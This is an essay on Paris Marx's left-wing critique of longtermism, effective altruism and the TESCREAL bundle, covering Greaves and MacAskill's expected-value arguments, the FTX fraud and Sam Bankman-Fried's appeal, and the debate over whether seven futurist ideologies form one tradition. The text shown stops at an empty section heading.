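# Paris Marx's critique of longtermism, effective altruism and the TESCREAL ideologies

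## Who Paris Marx is and what he criticises

Paris Marx is a Canadian writer and podcaster who criticises the technology industry from the political left. Since 2022 he has argued that longtermism, effective altruism and several related beliefs serve Silicon Valley's billionaires and shape what the AI industry builds and how governments regulate it. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Longtermism, which many effective altruists hold, is the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who is a repeat guest on Marx's podcast, explains most of the philosophy there. Another repeat guest is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who used to work on AI ethics at Google. Marx's own analysis is mainly political.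 He asks who profits from these ideas and which present problems they help people to ignore.

### Marx's work and political standpoint

Marx has a master's degree in geography from McGill University and lives in Newfoundland. In April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown, he started Tech Won't Save Us, a weekly interview podcast that he now makes in partnership with the American magazine The Nation. The show is left-wing by its own description, and its stated inspiration is the Luddites, the English textile workers of the 1810s who broke machines that threatened their wages and trade. Its premise is that technology is inseparable from politics. Companies develop technology under what the podcast's website calls "capitalist imperatives", which include controlling workers and commercialising everything. On this view, the owners' interests decide what companies build and how people use it.

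Marx applied the premise to transport before he applied it to AI. His first book, *Road to Nowhere* (2022), is about Silicon Valley's plans for cars and cities, and its targets include Elon Musk and Uber. According to New Books Network's summary, Marx argues that many of the worst features of a society built around the car follow from particular policy decisions, often made in the interest of capital. If that is right, a new kind of vehicle will not remove them.

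He reasons the same way about longer lives. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has spoken of adding ten years to people's lifespans. In *Sam Altman Does Not Care About You*, as quoted by the blog Pixel Envy, Marx replied that anyone serious about that goal would look to public policy and to getting the American political system to act on it. He granted that new technologies have often lengthened and improved lives, but objected that when billionaires speak of "technological innovation" they mean letting venture-funded companies release whatever they like with little regulation.

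After seven years as a freelancer, Marx also started a newsletter, Disconnect. He explained in the launch announcement, *Welcome to Disconnect*, that pitching articles and fighting to defend his perspective had become too much work. In the opening essay, *We need to challenge Silicon Valley*, he wrote that the industry always has a wonderful future to sell, such as self-driving cars or cities on Mars, to distract the public from the harm that companies do now. This idea runs through nearly everything he has since written about AI.

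That is a claim about purpose as well as effect, and the two need different evidence. Attention to a distant future may crowd out attention to present harms even if everyone who talks about that future is sincere. Showing that distraction is the purpose requires some evidence of what executives believe and intend. Marx usually asks who gains from a doctrine. The answer may explain why rich people fund it and repeat it, but a doctrine can be convenient for billionaires and still be true, so the political reading needs the philosophical objections that Torres supplies.

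### The ideas under attack

Effective altruism goes back to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, however far away the victims live. Many accounts, including the Deccan Herald's *The techno futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's mania*, trace the movement to Singer. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, coined the name in 2011, as the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) recounts in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*. Early effective altruists concentrated on comparing charities, and some recommended "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income.

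MacAskill became the public face of longtermism with his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The definition of longtermism given above follows his, and he pairs it with the claim that people not yet born matter morally no less than people alive today. This view is modest because it makes the long-term future one key priority among others. In academic work, MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves have gone much further, writing that when we evaluate actions we can often, in the first instance, ignore everything that happens in the first hundred or even thousand years. Philosophers call this more demanding view strong longtermism, and a person can consistently reject it while accepting the modest one. Torres quotes the passage in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, an essay published in the magazine Current Affairs in 2021, and critics aim much of their argument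 at this stronger version.

The third term, existential risk, comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who introduced it in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford three years later. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Because the loss must be permanent, a disaster that killed billions of people would not count if the survivors could eventually rebuild. Bostrom described a breakdown of global civilisation that fell short of an existential disaster as "a potentially recoverable setback". A world in which everyone survived under a tyranny that could never end might well count.

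The definition then depends on what "potential" means. Torres reads the word as far from neutral, and as including settling the universe, replacing humanity with a "posthuman" species and creating enormous numbers of conscious beings inside computer simulations. The short definition entails none of this, which Torres takes from Bostrom's other writing on what future is worth having.

Longtermists came to focus on AI by ranking existential risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in a thousand from climate change and about one in ten from superintelligent machines. He meant machines more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Many longtermists also think such a machine could bring the greatest possible benefits. Torres cites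 Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and a major funder of the field, as saying that if humanity gets AI right, all the other risks become much more manageable. Seeing AI as both the worst danger and the best hope helps explain how people with similar beliefs about it can end up campaigning against it, regulating it or building it.

The critics disagree about where longtermism came from. Marx calls effective altruism its foundation. Crary says it began in Silicon Valley, and that describing it as a late branch of effective altruism hides this. Torres traces it to Bostrom. Torres's account fits the dates best, at least for existential risk. Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" nine years before effective altruism had a name, and his institute was in Oxford, not Silicon Valley, although it later took large sums from Tallinn and Musk.

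### Émile P. Torres and Timnit Gebru

Torres once worked within the longtermist tradition and spent several months as a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded. When Torres first appeared on the podcast, they were a doctoral candidate at Leibniz University Hannover. They later took a postdoctoral position at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and published *Human Extinction*, a history of thinking about the end of humanity.

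Torres clearly influenced Marx. In the 2021 essay, Torres warned readers not to confuse longtermism with long-term thinking. Marx's first major article on longtermism, published a year later, drew the same distinction and credited Torres for the explanation of why longtermists care about simulated minds.

Torres is also personally involved in the dispute. In 2021 they wrote that three colleagues had withdrawn from collaborations under pressure from longtermists after Torres self-published a short critique of longtermism. Readers can check Torres's quotations from Bostrom or MacAskill against the books and papers, but Torres's reports of how people in the movement behave in private are harder to verify and come from someone who had by then broken with it.

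Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI research team until, in her account, the company fired her. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which she still directs. She works in what the critics call AI ethics, meaning work on the harms that AI does to people now. They contrast it with AI safety, meaning work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Gebru brought Marx a dispute over which harms of AI researchers and governments should deal with first, in addition to the case against a moral philosophy that Torres gave him.

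### From longtermism to the whole AI industry

In 2022 Marx criticised longtermism. The first Torres episode, *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite*, came out in May. According to its notes, longtermism gives billionaires a framework to justify ignoring humanity's crises while they accumulate wealth and pursue space colonisation. Torres returned on 20 October for *Don't Fall for the Longtermism Sales Pitch*, recorded while MacAskill's book was getting wide and mostly friendly coverage. On 14 November Marx (2022) published *Elon Musk's useful philosopher* in the British magazine the New Statesman, days after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of effective altruism's largest donors. The article disputes several of MacAskill's assumptions, including that the arrival of AGI is inevitable, which Marx called "techno-determinism". This objection follows from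 Marx's premise that people with interests decide where technology goes.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. Gebru first appeared on 19 January 2023, in *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*. The title nearly repeats that of the October episode, with AI in place of longtermism.

Over the rest of 2023, Marx used Disconnect to criticise the beliefs of people who build and finance AI. His articles included *AI won't save the world* and *Why Silicon Valley is bringing eugenics back*, and he also wrote about Altman's brief removal from OpenAI that November. In *The religion of techno optimism*, he responded to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who believes that technology guided by free markets will deliver a better future. Marx wrote that hopes for a god-like AI often feel more like a religion than a commercial pursuit.

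Marx places Andreessen, who is not a longtermist of MacAskill's kind, with effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible, led by markets and with little regulation. Its supporters mock people who fear that AI will destroy humanity as "doomers". Torres's third episode, *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley* (14 December 2023), discussed this split and TESCREAL, an acronym that Gebru and Torres use for seven ideologies, including longtermism and effective altruism, that they treat as one tradition.

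Marx's critique widened most when it took in accelerationists as well as longtermists. The two camps disagree about whether to slow AI down, so criticising them together requires showing that what they share matters more than this disagreement, which a critic of longtermism alone doesn't have to do.

Gebru's second appearance, *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, dates from 18 January 2024 and covers, among other things, how AI companies had shaped regulation. By that year Marx was also criticising scientists with no obvious stake in longtermism. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's chatbots, had left Google in 2023 and become known for warning that AI might wipe out humanity. When Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in autumn 2024, Marx (2024) responded with *Geoffrey Hinton's misguided views on AI*, first written for the Toronto Star. He praised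 Hinton's contributions to the field and his donation of half his prize money to a group that trains Indigenous people to run safe water systems, but argued that the warnings could distract from AI's real consequences. Marx objects to the warning itself and does not tie Hinton to longtermism in the article.

The podcast still covered longtermism in 2025, alongside other subjects. Torres took part in a January bonus episode, *Do we live in a simulation?*, which also dealt with data centres. Gebru returned on 13 March for *AI Hype Enters Its Geopolitics Era*. In *The Roots of Elon Musk's War on Empathy*, on 8 May, the journalist Julia Carrie Wong discussed longtermism and the Christian right as part of the background to Musk's politics. The linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at Gebru's institute, discussed their book *The AI Con* in *Generative AI is Not Inevitable*.

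Marx stated his position most severely in late October 2025, in *Generative AI is a societal disaster*. He called the threat of superintelligence fabricated, and Altman's public warnings about it a calculated move to draw attention away from deepfakes, dependence on chatbots and the environmental harm caused by data centres. He wrote that the move worked partly because plenty of people in the industry were already primed to believe in the threat.

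In 2026 Marx has written mostly about data centres. His second book, *Hyperscale*, is about the giant facilities behind the AI boom and the communities that oppose them, and the Financial Times longlisted it for its business book of the year. According to the book's website, the greatest threat is an environmental disaster already under way and "not the specter of AI overlords". Gebru is among those who endorsed the book. The podcast has also moved towards this subject. The Nation's list of its 2026 episodes includes several on data centres, one in August with the writer Gil Durán on the tech billionaires' turn to far-right politics, and one on 19 November with the critic Ed Zitron on whether trouble at the chipmaker Nvidia could cause an AI collapse. No title on the list mentions longtermism or effective altruism.

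Marx still makes the older argument, however. In September 2026, while the book was on pre-order, the podcast re-ran *Data Vampires*, its four-part series on data centres. The last part includes an interview with Torres about the future that Silicon Valley is trying to build. On Disconnect that autumn, Marx told readers that generative AI is harming people today and that there is no need to waste time on "science fictional scenarios".

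## The case against longtermism and effective altruism, and the collapse of FTX

Marx made his fullest case against longtermism in his November 2022 *New Statesman* essay, a response to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. His moral objection is that MacAskill's reasoning about future people could justify neglecting people alive now. His political objection is that MacAskill tells readers to donate to good causes, which leaves the wealth and power of billionaires unchallenged. The essay does not mention FTX's bankruptcy, which other critics soon used as evidence against the whole movement.

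### From equal concern to a trade-off

Marx begins by agreeing with MacAskill that politicians and companies rarely look past the next election or earnings report, and that poverty and climate change call for much longer planning. He also writes that the idea of counting future people equally "seems to make sense". In his account, longtermism differs from ordinary long-term thinking because it combines this equal concern with very large numbers of future people. If someone living a million years from now matters as much as someone alive today, and trillions of people may live in the future, then a society with limited resources has to choose. It can improve the lives of the 8 billion people alive now, or it can leave many of them to suffer and spend the money on making sure that the trillions come to exist. Marx thinks longtermists and their billionaire backers readily choose the second option.

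Marx treats the conclusion as bad enough to discredit whatever reasoning leads to it, without saying which step is wrong. This is a fair way to argue, but the conclusion also depends on two assumptions that he leaves unstated.

One assumption is that it is a loss if future people never come to exist, which equal concern for present and future people does not imply. Someone can believe that careless burial of nuclear waste wrongs its victims ten thousand years from now as much as it would wrong victims next year, and still deny that failing to create a happy person wrongs anybody. Someone who takes this view has much less reason to put preventing extinction above everything else. The other assumption is that people should choose by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

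The premise that trillions of people may live in the future is the least vulnerable part of the longtermist argument. Longtermists can reach a large number without the vast populations of digital minds that Marx ridicules. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the academic case, a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion lives in each century, gives an expected 100 trillion future people.

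### Where the enormous numbers come from

Marx writes that MacAskill co-authored a paper arguing that there could be 10⁴⁵ (a 1 followed by 45 zeros) digital people in the Milky Way, a figure Marx calls "ludicrous." A hypothetical example, using a probability that neither Marx nor MacAskill gives, shows why such a number worries critics. If a project raised the chance of all those lives existing by 10⁻³⁰, about the chance of winning a one-in-ten-billion lottery three times in a row, the expected gain would be 10⁴⁵ × 10⁻³⁰, or 10¹⁵ lives. That is 125,000 times the number of people alive today. By this arithmetic, the project would be worth more than saving everyone on Earth, although it would almost certainly achieve nothing.

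The figure of 10⁴⁵ future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) is the largest of six scenarios taken from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*, not their estimate of the future population. It assumes that a civilisation with digital minds fills the galaxy for 10¹¹ centuries. The smallest scenario, in which humanity stays on Earth for as long as a typical mammal species and creates no digital minds, has 10¹⁴ lives. Greaves and MacAskill use an expected 10²⁴ future beings for their main calculation, and repeat it with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴.

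Marx's "could be" is therefore accurate, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the argument rests on the top figure. He is right that speculative scenarios matter, though. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the largest scenario a person gives any credence to tends to determine the average, and they think the true expected number must be well above 10²⁴.

They then compare ways to spend $100. Insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria, save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 of a life on average. For projects that reduce the risk of extinction, they multiply the reduction by the expected number of future beings.

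| Lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 | 10²⁴ future beings | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If there will be 10¹⁴ future beings, only spending on AI risk saves more lives per dollar than bednets, and the AI figures have the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe from AI this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence and rely on expert judgement, which tends to put the risk between 1% and 10%. If both percentages they assume were 0.001% instead, the AI spending would save only 0.001 lives per $100,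 far fewer than bednets would. They call such low figures unreasonable but concede that this is contentious.

To answer the paper, a critic therefore has to argue that the risk of catastrophe is far smaller than 0.1%, that nobody can usefully reduce it, or that expected value is the wrong guide. Dismissing galactic civilisations as science fiction does not do this. Neither does Marx's argument against MacAskill that artificial general intelligence is not inevitable, since a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is enough for the paper's argument.

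### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let a minute chance of an enormous benefit outweigh a certain, ordinary one. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble's expected value is a million lives, a thousand times that of the safe option, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. Most people think it at least permissible to save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill call this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

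They have two replies. The first, from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, is that every alternative has unpleasant consequences too. Suppose a series of gambles begins with a certain benefit, and each gamble has a slightly lower chance of success than the last but a far larger prize. A person who refuses to follow the series to its fanatical end must at some point hold that no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in the odds. That also seems unreasonable, so the puzzle doesn't straightforwardly count against expected value.

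Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities in the real case are not so small. They estimate that $1 billion of AI safety spending has a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. Cyclists wear helmets on a 35-mile ride to guard against a risk of death of about one in a million, and this is not considered fanatical. The reply answers the 10⁻³⁰ example, which the paper's argument does not depend on. It works less well for ordinary donors. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a $10,000 donation might change the odds by one in ten billion, and they accept that this may be too small to take seriously.

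The defence therefore works best for governments and for people who can give away a billion dollars. This fits Marx's suspicion that longtermism suits the very rich, though it does not make the defence false.

### The repugnant conclusion and the charge of mass death

Marx's most serious accusations concern what MacAskill would accept for the sake of the future. He writes that MacAskill supports what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion", that for any population of people with excellent lives, a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. This follows from the total view, on which a population is better if it has more total well-being. For example, 10 billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion, while 2 trillion people with a well-being of 1 each have a total of 2 trillion.

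In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill leans towards the total view and considers the repugnant conclusion a drawback of that view but not a refutation. He had already joined 28 other philosophers in a public statement that a theory of population can imply the conclusion and still be acceptable. But he is not certain of the total view, so to allow for rival views he recommends acting as if a new life improves the world only when its well-being is above a low but positive threshold.

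Marx therefore has a basis for the charge but overstates it. He describes the conclusion as advice to maximise the number of people born, provided that their lives are slightly good. But under the total view, more people are not always better. In the example above, ten billion excellent lives rank above 900 billion barely good ones. MacAskill's case for longtermism also does not depend on the total view. Greaves and MacAskill adopt it to simplify their sums and argue that other theories of population give similar results. Some of their AI scenarios involve no change in population size. If a dictator used AI to rule forever, the future might have just as many people but be much worse, and preventing this would be valuable even to someone who saw no point in creating extra people.

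Marx also writes that MacAskill puts the existence of those future trillions first "even if that means crises, suffering and mass death in the near-term", but he quotes no passage in which MacAskill says this. In the book, MacAskill warns that people who calculate that a harmful act will do more good than harm are almost always mistaken, and that harming people is plausibly wrong even when it would lead to the best outcome. In the academic paper, Greaves and MacAskill claim a duty to put the far future first only where doing so violates no serious moral constraint, and they allow that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong whatever is at stake.

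The limit covers what longtermists may do to people, but it hardly restricts whom they may decline to help. At $4,000 a life, $1 billion could save about 250,000 people from malaria. A donor who gives it to AI safety instead kills nobody, but those people may die. Greaves and MacAskill defend this choice, which is close to the trade-off Marx began with. Every donor leaves somebody unhelped, and anyone who funds a hospital could have bought bednets. Strong longtermism differs in that the beneficiaries are mostly people who may never exist, and the calculations will nearly always come out in their favour.

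### Donations, taxes and the power of the rich

The political half of the essay concerns MacAskill's advice to his readers. MacAskill argues that giving up plastic or meat achieves less than donating to organisations that campaign on the same issues, and that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Marx expects this to lead to a call for nationalisation or for governments to phase out fossil fuels, but MacAskill advises readers to donate to effective non-profits. Marx also cites MacAskill's enthusiasm for charter cities, which would make their own laws outside the control of the surrounding state, and his question about why countries did not let people buy Covid vaccines on the open market. Marx thinks these show that MacAskill shares the outlook of the technology elite. He argues that a movement that depends on donations suits rich people who do not want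 governments to tax them.

Philosophers call this the institutional critique of effective altruism, which holds that the movement treats the symptoms of unjust institutions and neglects collective action to change them. Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, replied in 2018 that effective altruists are committed to doing the most good by whatever means work, and that this principle does not favour charity over politics. If a campaign for a wealth tax would help more people than bednets, an effective altruist ought to join the campaign. Critics who want institutional change whether or not it does more good would have to explain why people should accept less help for those who are badly off.

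The examples in the strong longtermism paper also count against the claim that longtermists ignore the state. Greaves and MacAskill mostly discuss how a whole society should spend its money. They praise a $71 million NASA survey of asteroids, consider spending $250 billion on health systems, and suggest a sovereign wealth fund for future generations. However, Marx's complaint is about power, and none of these would take much power away from billionaires.

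Berkey defends a principle and Marx describes a movement, so both can be right. A movement could be open in theory to taxing billionaires and still seldom study the idea, because results are hard to measure or because its donors would dislike the answer. Marx does not show that this happened. He writes that effective altruists want the affluent to keep their fortunes so they can donate some of the money, but he names no effective altruist who says so. He also does not compare the good that a campaign for higher taxes could do with the good that donations have done.

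That good is considerable. Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024) reports that three organisations MacAskill co-founded had moved more than $300 million to charities by 2024. If a quarter of the money did as much good as bednets, it saved nearly 19,000 lives. Marx's essay barely discusses this work. But longtermists cannot easily take credit for it, since Greaves and MacAskill use bednets as the standard that spending on the far future is supposed to beat.

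### Bankman-Fried and the end of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, got his money by fraud. MacAskill met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Crary writes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that MacAskill advised Bankman-Fried to channel his altruism into earning to give. MacAskill gives a slightly different account on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He says Bankman-Fried was already active on a forum about utilitarianism, which judges acts by the well-being they produce, and was weighing up earning to give, politics and journalism. They had lunch and discussed careers. Six months later Bankman-Fried had an internship at the trading firm Jane Street, where he later worked and, MacAskill believes, gave away perhaps half his pay.

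He then co-founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and in 2019 he co-founded FTX, an exchange where other people could trade. Several of Alameda's early staff left after a dispute in which they called him reckless. By the end of 2021 investors valued FTX at $40 billion. MacAskill became an unpaid, part-time adviser to its charitable Future Fund in January 2022. Crary reports that the fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised, and roughly $7 million to fellowships, prizes and similar projects.

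FTX collapsed in November 2022 and left customers about $8 billion short, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. The judges wrote that he had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on property, political contributions and investments (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, Associated Press).

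Bankman-Fried argued that his investments were sound and that people would have got their money back over time. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the court held that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, whatever he believed about returning it later. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported that he applied for a presidential pardon the same week. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

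Marx discussed the FTX case on his podcast in December 2022, in *FTX Goes to Zero w/ Molly White* (2022). White runs a website that chronicles cryptocurrency failures, and the episode's notes direct listeners to Marx's New Statesman essay. He returned to the case with the journalist Jacob Silverman on 9 November 2023, after the verdict. The description of *Sam Bankman-Fried is Guilty w/ Jacob Silverman* (2023) presents Bankman-Fried's bad traits as common across Silicon Valley. The notes also mention Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for deceiving investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos.

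This is a criticism of the technology industry more than of effective altruism. If many technology executives share Bankman-Fried's traits, including executives with no interest in effective altruism, the philosophy is a less likely explanation for the fraud.

### Cause, credibility and money

Some critics do blame the philosophy. Vice's *OK WTF Is Longtermism* said that questions about how to do the most good were at the core of Bankman-Fried's fall. It also described effective altruism as the belief that the best way to help the future is to become as rich and powerful as possible now, but that is only one career option within the doctrine.

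David Z. Morris argues more carefully, in *“Earn to Give” and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, that Bankman-Fried was a born gambler and that earning to give made his interest in money look virtuous. Morris quotes Bankman-Fried, who said on FTX's podcast in 2020 that an extra dollar matters less to a person the richer they get, but that this is much less true of money for donation, because the world's problems are so large.

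That idea affects how much risk a donor should take. Suppose someone with $1 billion can bet it all, with a 51% chance of doubling the money and a 49% chance of losing everything. Someone who wanted the money for personal use would refuse, since a second billion adds little comfort and losing the first would be a disaster. A donor who values every dollar equally should accept, because the bet has an expected value of $1.02 billion. The same donor should bet again after each win, even though the chance of having anything left after ten rounds is about one in 840. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, recalled an interview in which Bankman-Fried said that he would gamble the whole world on slightly favourable odds.

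This makes it plausible that crude expected-value reasoning encouraged him to take reckless risks. But betting one's own fortune is not fraud, and taking customers' deposits requires a further step. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he had feared the trial would reveal a cost-benefit analysis of the fraud, but that this did not seem to be what had happened once he learned the details. The fraud was also a terrible bet from a utilitarian point of view. MacAskill cited research by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who found that white-collar criminals seldom weigh up their crimes and often do not think of their actions as fraud.

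MacAskill has an obvious interest in this explanation. But he did not claim the ideas were harmless. He worried that Bankman-Fried's good works had made him feel entitled to do wrong, or that Bankman-Fried had learned to pay too little attention to what could go wrong. The verdict does not settle the matter, because prosecutors did not have to prove why Bankman-Fried wanted the money. He may have been sincere, as Justia's *Maybe Sam Bankman-Fried Is an Altruist and a Crook* (2023) suggested. Lawfare's reviewer of Morris's book found its wider attempt to blame effective altruism scattered, but useful for understanding technology leaders who believe they are saving the world.

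There is much better evidence that the movement made Bankman-Fried more credible. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, had presented him on its podcast as a good example of an ambitious, high-impact career, and withdrew the endorsement on 17 November 2022. His promise to give away his fortune also helped him seem different from other billionaires. It is harder to say how many customers trusted FTX for this reason, because the company also had celebrity endorsements, a Super Bowl advertisement and investment from leading venture capital firms. MacAskill says that one person who had left Alameda after the dispute still kept most of his life savings with FTX.

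MacAskill called the fraud "utterly abominable". He said little in public about the details for more than a year because a charity whose board he sat on had hired a law firm to investigate its links with FTX and did not want those involved to speak. He later stressed that people should not be certain of utilitarianism and that even utilitarians have strong reasons to follow firm moral rules. He has not given up the movement's principles, according to a listener's summary in the forum thread *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF & EA* (2024).

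The movement had also come to depend on Bankman-Fried's money, though only briefly. On 80,000 Hours' podcast, Rob Wiblin introduced him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, and said he had been fairly obscure two years before. Much of this money was only promised, and effective altruists had been raising money for global health long before FTX existed. But their other major donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also a technology billionaire. He was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which in 2020 was the only large foundation with a major focus on the risks of advanced AI. Marx's worry about a movement that relies on the very rich would apply even if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

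## TESCREAL: whether seven ideologies form one tradition

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they regard as a single tradition. The idea lets Marx criticise people who want governments to restrain AI together with people who want governments to leave it alone. Torres explained it to him on Tech Won't Save Us in December 2023. Gebru and Torres set out the full case in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal First Monday in 2024.

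### The seven ideologies

The letters follow roughly the order in which the ideologies appeared.

- Transhumanism is the aim of radically improving human bodies and minds through technology. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word. Globaia, an online guide to the paper, dates the word to 1957 and the modern movement to the late 1980s.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. Max More founded it around 1990. Its members trusted free markets to develop the technology, and their official reading list included Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*.
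- Singularitarianism is the belief that technological change will soon become too fast for people today to comprehend. Its best-known advocate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects humans to merge with AI and puts this "singularity" in 2045.
- Cosmism, in the modern form proposed by the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, adds the hope of spreading through space and re-engineering whole galaxies. Goertzel also popularised the term "artificial general intelligence".
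- Rationalism is a community that tries to reason better by studying cognitive biases and the mathematics of probability and decisions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded its main website, LessWrong, around 2009.
- Effective altruism and longtermism complete the list. The word "longtermism" dates only from 2017.

Torres told Marx that Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are variants of transhumanism with different emphases. The first four letters therefore stand for something close to one ideology, and few people would object to grouping them. Most of the dispute is about whether rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism belong with them.

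### Common ancestry and common belief

The evidence for a connection is partly biographical. In the 1990s the Extropians ran an email list on which Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel exchanged ideas. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel later founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference where Bostrom and Goertzel spoke. Yudkowsky went on to start the rationalist community, and Bostrom supplied longtermism with the concept of existential risk. Torres can therefore trace longtermism back to the Extropians through people who knew one another.

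Torres also argues that the seven ideologies look forward to the same future. In a passage quoted in Mindplex's *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres describes a world of "radical abundance" in which people re-engineer themselves, become immortal and settle the universe in their trillions, with a superintelligent machine as the most direct way to get there. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the First Monday paper, Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres find four things the ideologies share: their history and members, a belief that either paradise or doom is coming, discriminatory attitudes, and influence backed by billionaires' money.

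The argument for a shared history is weakest for effective altruism. Gebru and Torres trace all seven ideologies back to eugenics, but the blog post *Against TESCREALISM* replies that neither Singer nor the movement's two founders are eugenicists. It adds that overlapping membership is no reason to lump two movements together. The post answers Gebru and Torres, not Marx, as does Brennan's longer essay in the magazine Asterisk, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2024, under the name ozymandias.

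Brennan accepts that the concept helps outsiders follow arguments about AI, because people on opposite sides often share premises they seldom state. They assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists or Extropians. *Against TESCREALISM* gives the example of Brian Tomasik, an effective altruist whose main aim is to prevent extreme suffering and who opposes digital minds and space settlement.

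Torres's career supports this objection. Torres was a longtermist and now rejects longtermism, so a person can start in the tradition without keeping its beliefs. Shared origins are a reason to look for shared beliefs, but critics still need evidence of those beliefs in what people say and do now.

Torres told Marx that effective altruism is a broad movement in which some members think longtermism is "nuts", and later wrote in an FAQ that people who care only about global poverty or animal welfare do not count as TESCREALists. It is less clear whether Torres would count someone who buys bednets and fears AI but has no wish to live forever or settle Mars, because neither the interview nor the FAQ gives a rule for how many of the beliefs a person must hold.

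If the global health work is also exempt from the tradition, then "effective altruism" in TESCREAL refers mainly to the movement's longtermist part, which the final L already covers. Torres replies that many of the movement's leaders have moved towards longtermism. Brennan notes that large funders such as Open Philanthropy still fund both causes that help people now and causes that protect the future. A critic can reasonably say that longtermism has gained influence in effective altruism, but this doesn't make the malaria charities part of a plan to colonise space.

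Some of Torres's evidence concerns ways of reasoning that rationalists and longtermists do share. Yudkowsky once argued that an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye would be worse than one person enduring 50 years of torture. Suppose a speck is a trillionth as bad as a day of torture. Fifty years is about 18,250 days, so more than 18,250 trillion specks would be worse. Greaves and MacAskill likewise multiply small chances by huge populations.

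Torres thinks the example shows how extreme the rationalists' conclusions can be. Brennan answers that analytic philosophy is full of repugnant cases meant to test moral principles, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on this one. But Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their philosophy, and that this is the danger. Many of them talk of "getting off the crazy train", meaning they refuse to follow an argument past a certain point, but they find it hard to say why they stop where they do.

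### A family dispute

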